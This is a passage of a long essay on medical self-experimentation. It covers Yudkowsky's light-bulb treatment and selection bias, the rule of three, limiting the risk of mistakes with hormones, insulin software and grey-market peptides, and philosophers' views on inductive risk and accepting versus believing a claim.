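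Even if two treatments have equal average results, the second may help all, some or none of the people whom the first has failed. Suppose a light box helps half of all patients and a bright room also helps half. If both help the same patients, because some people respond to light and others don't, a bright room will help no one whom a light box has failed. If the two responses are unrelated, it will help half of those people. If a bright room helps exactly the patients whom a light box doesn't, it will help all of them. A trial that gives each patient only one of the treatments will produce the same averages in all three cases. To distinguish the cases, researchers would have to give the same patients both treatments in turn, or recruit only people whom a light box hadn't helped and randomly assign them to a bright room or to more weeks with the box.

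No such trial seems to have appeared. The closest is a design published by Giordano, Longo and colleagues (2025), *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder*, for comparing a light box with a lamp whose curved reflector lights a whole room with parallel rays, like sunlight. They have not published results, and their criteria, like those of the earlier trial, do not select patients who did not improve with a light box. Visser and colleagues are recruiting 231 patients, but to compare places and times for ordinary light therapy. The American Academy of Family Physicians, in *Phototherapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder*, still recommends 30 to 60 minutes at 2,500 to 10,000 lux each morning. For someone starting treatment, the bright-room trial gives no reason to depart from this advice, except that a bright room lets the patient move around.

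### Choosing an example because it worked

The trial also has some bearing on Yudkowsky's judgement of the experts. He had guessed that researchers might well have overlooked an obvious experiment, and he was largely right. Earlier researchers had treated patients in brightly lit rooms at clinics for up to two hours at a time, but Sandkühler and colleagues found no study that compared such a room with a light box and none that treated patients at home all day. They suspect the reason was cost, since lighting a room that brightly was prohibitively expensive before LEDs became cheap. If so, the gap is weaker evidence of the bad incentives that Yudkowsky blames. He was also right about the gap even though no one had shown that the treatment was better.

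Readers of the book had a more basic objection, that Yudkowsky picked the light bulbs because they worked. One compared the story to a car crash that somebody survived by not wearing a seat belt. Such crashes happen, but they are no argument against seat belts, because a policy has to be judged by all the cases in which people follow it. A defender replied that Yudkowsky had written about the lamps on Facebook before he knew the result. That shows he didn't invent the prediction afterwards, but he could have announced several projects and put the successful one at the front of the book. The critic's complaint was that nobody knew how many of his other public positions had failed.

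This kind of selection removes most of the little evidence that the story provided about his judgement. Suppose somebody tries ten hunches and reports only one that worked. On the figures above, the good judge has a 99.7 per cent chance of at least one success and the poor judge has a 97.9 per cent chance, so the likelihood ratio falls from 1.4 to 1.02.

A long reader comment on the closing chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, makes a related point about untested ideas. Yudkowsky's analysis of incentives can suggest how likely society is to have neglected a good idea. Someone deciding whether to spend $600 needs to know how likely a neglected idea is to be good, which also depends on how many promising ideas are good. If society has neglected half of the good ideas and 95 per cent of the bad ones, and 30 per cent of promising ideas are good, a neglected one has an 18 per cent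 chance of being good. If only 5 per cent of promising ideas are good, the chance is under 3 per cent. With the payoffs assumed for the light bulbs, the break-even probability was 12 per cent, so the idea would be worth trying in the first case but not in the second.

The commenter thinks home experiments may lose money on average for the people who run them but still benefit society through the rare successes. The disagreement with Yudkowsky depends on what fraction of promising ideas are good, which neither of them knows and Yudkowsky doesn't estimate.

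Yudkowsky has a fair answer to part of this. He called the example cherry-picked when he introduced it, and he bases his case for distrusting some institutions on their incentives, using the bulbs as an illustration. He also thinks people dismiss single results too readily. He writes that they should "update hard on single pieces of evidence if you don't already have twenty others", and correct themselves later if they have gone too far.

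The advice to update strongly on a first result is mathematically sound for someone who knows nothing. Suppose a person considers every success rate for their hunches, from 0 to 100 per cent, equally likely. One success raises the expected rate from 50 to 67 per cent. If they had already seen 15 successes in 30 tries, one more would raise it only from 50 to 51.5 per cent. But people usually know something. Anyone aware that most home remedies for depression disappoint is closer to the person with 30 results, even before trying one. The advice also works only if the person counts the first result whether it is a success or a failure, rather than waiting for a success and then updating on it.

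### What a full record would show

Yudkowsky reports many of his failures, some of them outside medicine. Besides the diets and the Higgs bet, he mentions having endorsed the science writer Gary Taubes's theories about the causes of obesity, a contrarian claim on which he turned out to be badly wrong. He also lost money to a friend who bet that artificial intelligence would improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky expected. When a girlfriend had a headache and saw lopsided blobs of colour, he feared brain damage and worried that the emergency room was making her wait. She was having her first migraine, and he thinks the nurses knew it.

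| What Yudkowsky thought | What the experts thought or advised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 130 bulbs might work where a light box had failed | No published advice that he could find | Brienne was much better, though less so in the second winter |
| An anti-fungal shampoo would clear his dandruff | Eczema, to be treated with steroid cream | The dandruff cleared |
| The Bank of Japan was creating too little money | The bank disagreed, but many economists did not | The bank changed course and growth rose to 2.3 per cent |
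| His own ketogenic drink might control his weight | Existing recipes, which he thought worse | No lasting effect |
| The Shangri-La diet was worth trying | Eat less and exercise | It did not work for him |
| Physicists would not find the Higgs boson | They would | They found it |
| Taubes was right about obesity | Mainstream researchers disagreed | Yudkowsky decided he had been badly wrong |
| The headache might be a stroke | The emergency staff were not worried | It was a migraine |

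Three of the eight cases went Yudkowsky's way, and the Japanese one is debatable. One reader pointed out that Japan's output per working-age adult had not grown much more slowly than America's in the years before the policy change. Yudkowsky also hadn't worked out the policy himself. He had sided with economists who had a good record of predictions, which he considers far easier than becoming an expert. Somebody who believed in deferring to experts could have done so for the same reason. The ketogenic drink failed, but that is hard to count against him. By his account, every other attempt at long-term weight control through diet had failed too, so the result doesn't show that the experts knew better.

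The table cannot give a success rate, because Yudkowsky chose which cases to include. The rate would also depend on what counts as one try. The cheap bulbs from Hong Kong failed, and he would have recorded a failure if he had stopped there. Instead he bought better bulbs and recorded the whole project as a success. Continuing was sensible for Brienne, but counting all the attempts up to the first success as one try raises the success rate.

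To test whether to trust their own judgement, a person would have to write down each hunch before trying it, along with the experts' view, the result that would settle the question and a date for giving up. They would then count every entry, but compare themselves with the experts only on the entries where they disagreed.

Such a record takes a long time to become informative. With the success rates assumed above, and results as unclear as a good or bad winter, a good judge would need about 73 tries on average to reach a likelihood ratio of 10 in their favour. Yudkowsky expects only about one success of this kind a year. If every hunch had a clear outcome, the judge would need about 22 tries. This is a good reason to follow another piece of advice in his closing chapter, which is to bet on everything where one will find out the answer. Bets have definite outcomes and a person can make hundreds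 of them, although a good record on elections or sports results is only indirect evidence that they can out-think a psychiatrist.

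## Checking that the cost of a mistake is limited

Someone who tries 22 hunches to test their judgement also takes 22 risks. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of doing serious harm, the chance that at least one will is 20 per cent. Yudkowsky ran small risks with diets, shampoo and light bulbs. Other people try drugs, hormones and home-made medical devices on themselves, and they need to know beforehand how much harm a mistake could do. Seven questions cover most of what they need to know.

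| Question | Answer for the light bulbs |
|---|---|
| What does the test cost, including time and effort? | About $600, plus electricity and many hours of searching, buying and hanging |
| Can the test itself do harm? | Some people get headaches |
| What is lost by acting on a wrong result for years? | The running costs, and better treatments never tried |
| Would any harm show early? | Yes, within days or weeks |
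| Would it reverse on stopping? | A headache would, but a suicide in a bad winter would not |
| Does anyone else bear the harm? | Perhaps readers who copy the idea instead of using a light box |
| What is lost by delaying an effective treatment? | Little for Brienne, whom a light box had failed, but more for a new patient |

### The price and the danger of the test

People often leave out part of the price, even though it looks like the easiest thing to check. *Personal experimentation*, a post on Overcoming Bias, gives the example of living in Oxford for a month. The airfare is easy to count, but the trip may also involve a freezing afternoon of negotiating to get a credit card back from a cash machine. The post describes underestimating such hidden burdens as by far the biggest danger in trying new things. The light bulbs also have a hidden cost, which is electricity. If each of the 130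 bulbs draws 9 watts and all of them burn from 7:30 in the morning to nine at night, electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $350 over a five-month winter.

Experiments also interfere with each other. In van Nostrand and Branwen's interview, Branwen explains that if he starts one while another is running, he must either assume they are independent or do a much more complicated analysis of both. A six-month test therefore also takes up time he could have used to test other things.

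To avoid harm from the test itself, Branwen excludes whole classes of substances before he considers any particular one. He avoids injections, partly because he fears needles, but also because an air bubble or a contaminated batch would go straight into the blood. The digestive system filters out some of the danger of a swallowed substance. Van Nostrand objected that the blood thinner Coumadin, a risky drug, is a tablet, and Branwen agreed that the rule was imperfect. He also avoids benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives), the sedative GHB, nearly all opiates, and hormones, the last because of the stories bodybuilders tell about them.

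For substances outside those classes, he thinks about what could go wrong. He asks whether he could live with an addiction, as he can with caffeine but could not with methamphetamine. He prefers substances that act slowly, because he thinks people are less likely to become dependent on them. He considers whether he could easily take ten times the intended dose by accident, and what would happen if he did. He does not trust kits for testing the purity of street drugs, since a kit misses any impurity it isn't designed to detect, and the next batch may be worse. Even with these rules, he has taken risks. He thinks the greatest was taking LSD, which was illegal, without anyone he particularly trusted to watch over him.

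The advantage of such rules is that he doesn't need to estimate a very small probability, which he has no way of doing. He sometimes calculates costs and benefits, but he finds the sums too incomplete to settle anything, so he uses them to raise hard questions. He usually thinks about an experiment for months before starting. The disadvantage is that the rules ignore need. For example, a diabetic who needs insulin cannot follow a rule against injections.

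### Harm that comes later

A test that does no harm can still lead to a harmful long-term decision. Suppose a supplement causes a serious illness in 0.5 per cent of its users each year. Trying it for a month carries a risk of 0.04 per cent, but someone who decides that it works and takes it for 20 years runs a risk of nearly 10 per cent. Stopping a treatment can also do harm. People who wrongly blamed statins for their aching muscles did themselves little harm by skipping the tablets for a few weeks, but staying off them could leave them with a higher risk of heart attack for decades.

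The danger is much smaller if the harm appears early and goes away when the person stops. Van Nostrand (2026), in *We're All One Crisis Away From Taking Unlicensed Research Peptides*, reports on a few dozen interviews, mostly with people from her wider social circle, about self-treatment when the medical system has not helped. Three interviewees were transgender women who took oestrogen, and their stories were so similar that she combined them into one person, "Emily". Emily's doctors gave her prescriptions and blood tests but little useful information, so she learned mostly from other trans women. She wanted to know whether a longer-acting form of oestrogen was worth its higher price. Her doctor ordered daily blood tests for two weeks, which showed that it lasted longer in her body, but not by enough to justify the price.

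All forms of oestrogen gave Emily severe abdominal cramps. Another hormone, progesterone, relieved the pain but weakened her joints so much that she repeatedly injured herself. She gave it up and now takes periodic breaks from oestrogen instead. She felt safe experimenting because she expected any bad effects to be easy to detect and mostly reversible. Too much oestrogen can eventually cause heart problems and too little can cause osteoporosis (thinning of the bones), but blood tests detect a dangerous level long before the damage is done.

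The three women disagreed about genital surgery, which is irreversible, although they had roughly the same information. One decided against it, one accepted it with some reservations, and one would accept it only from surgeons in Thailand whom she considered better. Van Nostrand had the impression that they would have made each other's choices about hormones if their test results had been swapped. Surgery had no trial period to produce such results, and each had to weigh the trade-offs herself.

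Dana Lewis, a diabetic who builds software for her own treatment, had a more dangerous problem. Too much insulin can kill quickly, and too little slowly damages the organs. In 2014 her glucose monitor gave so many false alarms that she learned to sleep through them, and the manufacturer told her it worked for most people. She and Scott Leibrand, now her husband, wrote a program that called his phone when her blood sugar stayed low, so he could drive to her house and revive her. They and other collaborators then wrote OpenAPS, software that reads the monitor, calculates the dose that patients otherwise work out by hand, and sets it on an insulin pump.

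A fault in such a program could kill the user, so the programmers developed it in very small steps, starting with the alarm, which gave no insulin. They designed OpenAPS to err towards too little insulin, which does harm more slowly than too much, and let each user set it more aggressively over time. They also kept it within the pump's built-in limits. With these precautions, it would have been very hard for the software to do more harm than a person could do by not paying attention.

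### Harm to other people, and the cost of waiting

A self-experimenter can accept a risk for themselves but not for anyone else. Pugh, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *Self-censorship*, discuss the virologist Beata Halassy, who treated a recurrence of her breast cancer by injecting the tumour with viruses grown in her own laboratory. People close to her could have caught the viruses, which were live but mild. Patients who read of her success might also try something similar before standard treatments. Pugh and colleagues raise a related worry about a group who made their own COVID-19 vaccine, which might have falsely reassured them during the pandemic.

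According to the Daily Herald, the French immunologist Daniel Zagury feared that his experimental AIDS vaccine might damage the immune system, so he tried it on himself before giving it to anyone else. Soon afterwards he used it on a small group of children in Zaire. Three adults who later received the vaccine died. Investigators eventually dropped their case against him, but the US National Institutes of Health restricted its collaborations with him.

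Someone who tries an unproven treatment may also lose time in which a proven one would have worked. Halassy had already had a mastectomy, chemotherapy and a second operation, and the remaining options were not very effective against her type of cancer. Her oncologist agreed to monitor the tumour and to use conventional treatment if it grew, which would have given her some protection if the viruses had failed. The tumour shrank within two months, surgeons removed it, and she had been in remission for 45 months when the case report appeared. Pugh and colleagues note that she did not take the precaution of using clinical-grade viruses, which are purer than the research-grade ones she used. The case report doesn't explain why.

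Doing nothing can be dangerous too. Dana Lewis told Van Nostrand that for her all the risk lay in accepting the status quo. She was sure that a company would eventually sell a system like hers, but she might have died in her sleep before then. Following a practitioner's advice can also do harm. Van Nostrand's search for treatment included a year off work for five dental operations, and antibiotics that, she writes, did little except give her seasonal depression. The risk of an experiment should therefore be compared with the risk of whatever would happen without it, which is seldom zero.

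### What a run of safe tests proves

Several of these questions are about harm that the person has never seen, so having done something 30 times without trouble is not enough to answer them.

Suppose that each exposure has the same probability *p* of causing harm, independently of the others. The probability of *n* exposures in a row without harm is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely such a run becomes. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which the run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

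(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 exposures, 0.05^(1/30) is 0.905, so the limit is 9.5 per cent. For five exposures it is 45 per cent.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three.

| Exposures without harm | Exact upper limit for the risk per exposure | Rule of three |
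|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, drew surgeons' attention to the rule, as some surgeons were claiming that nobody had died in their series of keyhole operations. They looked at published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from damage to a major blood vessel. These series had so few patients that the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 in the largest and 12 in 100 in the smallest. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation on the basis of one such series.

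The rule shows only that 30 safe uses cannot exclude a 10 per cent risk, not that the risk is likely to be that high. For common harms, a small test can be enough. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that at a certain dose permanently damages the hearing of up to 31 per cent of patients. If seven patients take an added protective treatment and none of them loses any hearing, researchers can be 90 per cent confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31 per cent. To exclude a risk of 1 in 1,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence, they would need about 3,000 patients. Someone who takes one tablet a day would need about eight years to take that many doses.

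Zagury injected himself only once, which could exclude only a risk above 95 per cent. Radhakrishnan's *Self-experimentation* describes how Alexander Bogdanov, a Russian doctor and revolutionary, survived eleven transfusions of other people's blood and died after the twelfth. Even eleven safe transfusions could exclude only a risk above 24 per cent per transfusion.

The formula also assumes that exposures are independent, which is often wrong when one person repeats the same thing. If the danger is a contaminated batch, 30 doses from one clean bottle count as a single exposure. The thirtieth dose is safer than the formula implies if the danger is an allergy that would have appeared in the first few doses, and more dangerous if the harm builds up slowly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a 2007 guide for researchers, recommends checking, for any report of no harm, how thoroughly anyone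 looked for harm, how many people took part and for how long. A self-experiment usually has one participant, lasts a month or two, and can't detect a harm that the person doesn't feel.

### Where the limit comes from

The claim that a mistake would do little harm is a factual claim, and it needs justification like any other. Nobody would take a supplement that they thought had a 10 per cent chance of killing them. People who try one for a month believe that the risk is far smaller, and they are usually right, but that belief is justified by other people's pharmacology and safety trials, not by their own month of experience.

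The evidence that a mistake will do limited harm often comes from the same profession whose advice the person is ignoring. Barry Marshall swallowed the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* because other doctors doubted that it had a role in stomach ulcers. He developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach, and treated it with antibiotics that medical researchers had already tested. Halassy used a measles strain from a vaccine that doctors had given to children for decades, and a second virus known to cause flu-like symptoms at worst. Emily could use her blood tests only because researchers had worked out which hormone levels are dangerous. Dana Lewis distrusted the company that made her glucose monitor, but she relied on limits that engineers at another manufacturer had built into her pump. For the light bulbs, the main reason to expect no lasting injury is that people spend whole summers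 in daylight many times brighter than Yudkowsky's flat.

Someone can consistently reject experts' advice and still rely on their safety data. Advice combines the data with a judgement about what is worthwhile for a typical patient, and one person's circumstances may differ. Yudkowsky's argument about incentives can also favour the safety data, because a regulator who approves a drug that kills people can expect to be blamed. But a doubter should be able to give a reason like these for trusting the experts on harm and not on benefit. Someone who thinks the safety data are wrong too no longer has grounds for believing that a mistake would do them only limited harm.

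### Deaths among self-experimenters

The record of people who have experimented on themselves is another possible source for the limit. The physician Allen Weisse surveyed it in 2012. According to the reading notes of o957 (2025), *Self-Experimentation And Its Role In Medical Research*, he set aside 49 cases from before 1800 and kept 465 from the next two centuries. Pugh and colleagues report that he identified eight scientists who died as a direct result of experimenting on themselves, often with infectious diseases. One was Jesse Lazear, who took part in the 1900 experiments that identified mosquitoes as carriers of yellow fever. If all eight belong to the 465 cases, the death rate was 1.7 per cent.

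That figure is not a reliable estimate of the danger. Lawrence Altman, a doctor who wrote a history of self-experimentation, points out in the Daily Herald that there is no central database, so nobody knows how many people have done it. Surveys can include only recorded cases, and discoveries like Marshall's and dramatic deaths are more likely to be recorded. Surveys miss people who took something, noticed nothing and told nobody, which makes the death rate look too high, and people who ruined their livers without telling anyone, which makes the injury rate look too low. Most people in these records were also scientists working in their own field, so even an accurate death rate for them would be a poor guide to the risk for someone with no training who injects a substance bought online.

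### The case against grey-market peptides

Many people now do this. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some are powerful drugs. Tirzepatide, for example, causes substantial weight loss by imitating hormones that reduce appetite. Grey-market sellers offer peptides without approval or prescription, often labelled "for research only".

Van Nostrand asked for tirzepatide after illness and antibiotics had twice undone her progress in losing weight. Her doctor agreed, but her insurer refused to cover it. She could give up, pay $1,500 a month, or buy retatrutide, a newer drug that no regulator has approved, as her friends had. She writes that she was deeply grateful for that option. The users she interviewed gave similar reasons to the hormone users. They said that the most likely failures were obvious and recoverable, that success was easy to measure, and that the benefit was too important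 to miss. They were mostly unconcerned about very small or distant risks. The blogger Cremieux, who wrote a popular guide to obtaining peptides, told her that "people generally don't try to quantify tail risks". She found this true of her interviewees, but they weren't reckless in general, and one man who called himself unusually risk-tolerant said he would never ride a motorcycle.

The cardiologist Eric Topol called the use of grey-market peptides "unfounded and reckless", and Van Nostrand agrees in some cases. With retatrutide, the main worry is whether the vial contains what the seller claims. The drug itself looks very effective, and its developer, Eli Lilly, plans to apply for US approval in early 2027. But the FDA (2026), the US drug regulator, has not found retatrutide safe and effective for any condition, and warns that it does not review unapproved versions of such drugs for safety,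 effectiveness or quality. Sellers often offer a laboratory certificate of purity. *Retatrutide as a Unimolecular GIP/GLP-1/Glucagon Receptor Tri-Agonist*, a review from October 2026, explains that the usual purity test does not establish how much of the drug is in the vial, or whether the contents are sterile and free of endotoxins, bacterial poisons that can cause fever and shock. Buyers can also make mistakes mixing the powder with water and measuring the dose.

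The reports of deaths are hard to interpret. CBS News found documents linking two deaths to products sold as retatrutide (*Two deaths were reported to the FDA*, 2026). The reports are unverified, and *The Most Powerful Weight Loss Drug Yet Isn’t Approved* (Cara, 2026) adds that it is not certain that the products caused the deaths. In November, *FDA identifies safety concerns for compounded peptide injections, including reports of death* (2 Minute Medicine, 2026) covered the FDA's list of possible risks from GHRP-2 and ipamorelin, two peptides that raise growth hormone.

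Nobody knows how many people inject these products, or how many of them come to harm. Two deaths among a thousand users would be alarming, but among a million users, thousands would die in a year from other causes. *Unregulated Peptide Use in the Age of Biohacking* (2026) points out that harms may never reach the authorities, because users often don't tell their doctors, doctors don't ask, and product names are vague. A small number of reported deaths is therefore weak evidence of danger, but a user can't treat it as evidence of safety either.

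There are also doubts about BPC-157 itself, a peptide that people inject in the hope of healing injuries. *BPC 157 in Rodent Ischemia–Reperfusion Injury*, a review from September 2026, finds no consistent sign of toxicity in animal studies but warns that this does not prove safety, because most of the researchers were looking for benefits. The studies do not establish whether long-term use is toxic or causes cancer. Much of the evidence comes from a single research group, according to *From Regeneration to Analgesia* (2026). By comparison, *Therapeutic peptides in gerontology* (2026) reports that more than 7,700 people have taken part in trials of tirzepatide. If none of them had suffered a particular harm, the rule of three would put the rate of that harm below about 1 in 2,600 over the length of the trials.

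The same review mentions a theoretical concern that peptides such as BPC-157, which may promote blood vessel growth, could help a tumour grow. Animal studies have not shown more cancer. But if the concern is justified, a user would notice nothing for years, and stopping might not help by then. Feeling fine after a month of injections is therefore almost no evidence about that risk.

The FDA's own advisers are divided. In July 2026 a committee voted in favor of letting specialist pharmacies prepare BPC-157 and another peptide, against the advice of the agency's staff (Semuels, *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*, 2026). By the end of the two-day meeting it had backed six of the seven peptides under review (RAPS, *FDA advisory committee backs two more peptides, rejects one for compounding list*, 2026). The votes were narrow and do not bind the agency (ABC News, *FDA advisers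 narrowly vote to add 6 peptides*, 2026). If the FDA agrees, patients could get cleaner vials with more reliable doses, which would remove some of the danger but leave the question about cancer unanswered.

Van Nostrand is right that people turn to the grey market because they have problems that the medical system isn't solving, and a critic who compares the risk only with perfect safety ignores this. But the alternatives can change. After she made her decision, a partnership with Walmart significantly reduced the price of tirzepatide. Anyone who can now afford it is choosing between a drug that researchers have tested on thousands of people and a vial whose contents the buyer cannot check.

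## Trying, accepting and believing: what a low cost of error justifies

Someone who has checked that a mistake would cost little has a good reason to try a treatment. People often go further and say, "It was cheap to try, so I was right to disagree with my doctor." Whether that follows depends on whether they were testing the disputed claim, acting on it, believing it or asserting it. Testing a claim means doing something whose result could count for or against it. Acting on it means choosing as one would if it were true. Believing it means thinking it true, or at least probable, and asserting it means offering it to others as something they can rely on. Philosophers disagree about which of these the cost of error should affect, and one invented case makes their positions easier to compare.

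A man with asthma tries tablets that his doctor thinks are useless. He gives them an even chance of controlling his asthma and runs a blinded n-of-1 trial, in which the tablets beat the placebo in all five pairs. On the assumptions used earlier, the likelihood ratio is 19, and the probability he gives them rises from 50 to 95 per cent. He would like to stop using his old inhaler, which works but makes his hands shake.

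In the first version of the case, he is deciding whether to spend $600 on a year's supply of the tablets. His inhaler is in a drawer and a hospital is nearby, so if the tablets don't work, he loses only the money. In the second version, he is about to sail across an ocean alone. If he leaves the inhaler at home and the tablets don't work, he will die. His evidence is the same in both versions. Nearly everyone would agree that he should buy the tablets in the first version and pack the inhaler in the second. The dispute is about whether he should also believe, accept or claim to know different things in the two versions.

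### Testing an improbable claim

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought economics should guide the choice of what to test. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), whose manuscript is on FromThePage, he says that if one hypothesis takes two or three days to test and another takes a month, he would test the quick one first, "even if its apparent likelihood is a good deal less". He thought that judgements of likelihood were mostly subjective and that hypotheses arrive much faster than anyone can check them, so the main consideration is how much money, time, thought and energy each test takes. He made an exception for extreme cases, and would tell a man who claimed he could turn lead into gold that he didn't have time to make gold.

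It can make sense to test the less likely of two hypotheses first if its test is quicker. Suppose that at most one of the hypotheses is true, that each test is conclusive, and that the search ends when one succeeds. The quick test takes 3 days and has a 10 per cent chance of success, while the slow one takes 30 days and has a 40 per cent chance. Starting with the quick test takes 3 days plus a 90 per cent chance of 30 more, or 30 days on average. Starting with the slow one takes 30 days plus a 60 per cent chance of 3 more, or 31.8 days on average. The quick test should go first whenever its chance of success divided by the days it takes is higher than the same ratio for the slow test, which here means whenever its chance of success is above 4 per cent.

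The low price of the test is a reason to try the hypothesis sooner, but the hypothesis's probability remains 10 per cent. Peirce made the same point about abduction, his name for adopting a hypothesis in order to test it. He told his audience that abduction "commits us to nothing" and only puts the hypothesis on a list of cases to be tried. In *On the Justification of Abduction*, drafted a year earlier, he wrote that abduction concludes only "interrogatively", with a question. Nyrup, in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, develops this into a formal theory. He separates the question of which hypothesis to accept from that of which to pursue, and answers the second by comparing the expected consequences of pursuing each one.

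In the earlier text, Peirce describes a case in which a practical need appears to justify a belief. A general can win a battle only if his troops take a certain position immediately, and he has no time to send scouts. According to Peirce, logic requires the general to believe wholeheartedly that they can take it, although the same belief might be foolhardy if he had time to look. But the general should believe this because he has no other way to win, not because the cost of error is low. The argument might apply to a patient whom every other treatment has failed, but not to a man who owns an inhaler that works. Peirce also wanted scientists to be keen enough on a hypothesis to give the experiment a fair chance, but not to commit themselves to anything beyond doing it.

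Peirce's list of costs leaves out danger, and anyone who applies his rule to medicine has to add it. Sailing without the inhaler to test the tablets would take no extra money, time, thought or energy, but it could be dangerous.

### Accepting a hypothesis

The philosopher Richard Rudner thought that how bad a mistake would be also matters later, when a scientist decides whether to accept a hypothesis. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner 1953) starts from the fact that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. Anyone who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on the consequences of being wrong. We would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison, but we would settle for less confidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The chance of wrongly accepting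 or rejecting a hypothesis later came to be called inductive risk. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever put the question to themselves in that form.

On Rudner's view, the man with asthma may accept that the tablets work if being wrong would cost $600, but not if it would kill him. This partly supports the person who says "it was cheap to try", because when a mistake would do little harm, they may accept a claim on weaker evidence than a cautious doctor would want. But that evidence is no longer enough once they use the claim for something more dangerous.

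Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, starts from Rudner's argument and draws the opposite conclusion. If whether to accept a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be, and that depends on what people use the hypothesis for, then nobody can say once and for all whether to accept it. Jeffrey imagines tests on a batch of polio vaccine that make it probable, though not certain, that the batch contains no active virus. The probability might be high enough for inoculating a pet monkey but too low for inoculating a child, and nothing in the hypothesis determines which the vaccine is for. A scientist who accepts or rejects it will therefore mislead either the vet or the doctor. Always using the strictest standard would not help, because it would be too strict for uses where a mistake matters less. He concludes that scientists should state the probability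 and leave the decision to the people who have to act.

Jeffrey also explains why people commit themselves to improbable ideas. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates admits that he is not sure of everything he has said about how people gain knowledge, but insists that they will be better off if they look for it. Jeffrey calculates that if knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort of looking, then looking is rational even when the chance of success is one in a thousand. He adds that "faith" in such cases means committing oneself to a course of action, not agreeing that a thesis is true.

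For Jeffrey, then, the probability that the tablets work is 95 per cent both at home and at sea. The consequences of a mistake determine only whether the man buys the tablets and whether he packs the inhaler.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who announces a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that it is correct. Jeffrey answered that accepting hypotheses about probabilities is no more a scientist's job than accepting any others. But he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and he admitted that these might be fatal. He also conceded that his account does not look much like science as people know it, since textbooks print Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism without attaching a probability.

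Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument by looking at what scientists do before they can state any probability. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, discusses a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave female rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists later re-examined the slides of the rats' livers twice and counted different numbers of tumours. The second time, seven experts could not agree and took a majority vote. A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as harmless will make dioxin look safer than it is, and regulators may then fail to protect the public. Counting them all as cancer may lead to expensive, unnecessary rules. Regulators who receive only the totals do not know how the pathologists made these choices, so they cannot allow for them. Douglas therefore thinks that scientists must consider the consequences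 of their errors while they are doing the research. But she agrees with the philosopher Carl Hempel that a value judgement is never evidence for a hypothesis. Scientists can use the consequences of an error to decide which mistakes to risk, but they must not count a growth as a tumour because they hope to find one.

The same thing can happen in a symptom diary. Suppose one of the man's five wins was a borderline week, with some wheezing, which he counted as a win because so little depended on it. Counting it as a loss would have made the score four out of five and his probability 68 per cent instead of 95. His leniency does little harm while he is only deciding whether to spend $600. At sea, 95 per cent would be dangerously high, and by then he might have forgotten how he arrived at it. Jeffrey's advice to state a probability and let the user decide therefore works only if the person stating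 it has been equally strict about the evidence whatever the stakes, or has written down where they were lenient.

### Accepting something without believing it

"Accepting" a claim can mean being convinced of it or merely proceeding as if it were true. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen separates the two in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*. He describes belief as passive and a matter of degree, from an inkling to certainty, whereas acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing. A person who accepts a claim adopts a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not it feels true.

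Alston's *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith* gives an example from American football. The captain of the defending team thinks the opponents' most likely play is a run through the middle. He accepts that this is coming and positions his players to stop it, though he is not sure and would not be very surprised by another play. He cannot wait for better evidence because the other team is about to start. Unlike Cohen, Alston thinks that firm belief already includes a readiness to use the claim as a premise, so acceptance adds something only where belief is weak.

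Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another. In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter gives the example of a lawyer who accepts in court, but not at brunch with friends, that her client is innocent. Soter uses the distinction between acceptance and belief to explain why people sometimes seem to have practical reasons for believing something against the evidence. An athlete, for instance, might run faster if she believed she would win against the odds. Soter suggests that such reasons usually support acceptance rather than belief. The athlete prevents her real belief from having its normal effects on her reasoning and behaviour, and Soter thinks she does this with the same mental mechanisms people use to control their emotions.

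In the asthma case, the man can therefore accept at home that the tablets work and stop accepting it when he packs for the voyage, although he believes it to the same degree throughout. The low price gave him a good reason to accept the claim when buying tablets but no reason to believe it, and on Cohen's account he could not have made himself believe it by deciding to. A cheap test requires only that he use the claim as a working hypothesis, an attitude Alston describes as weaker than acceptance.

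### Whether the stakes change what a person knows

Some philosophers think that the cost of error affects belief itself, or at least whether a belief is justified. *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (Fantl and McGrath 2002) gives an example in which you are waiting in Boston for a train to Providence. A stranger says the ticket office told him that the train makes all the little stops, including Foxboro. If you would only slightly prefer an express, his word seems good enough for you to know that the train stops there. If instead your career depends on getting to Foxboro and you overhear the same remark, you would think that he might have misunderstood, and you would go and check. Fantl and McGrath conclude that you are justified in believing him in the first case but not in the second, although your evidence is the same. By "justified" they mean having evidence good enough for knowledge.

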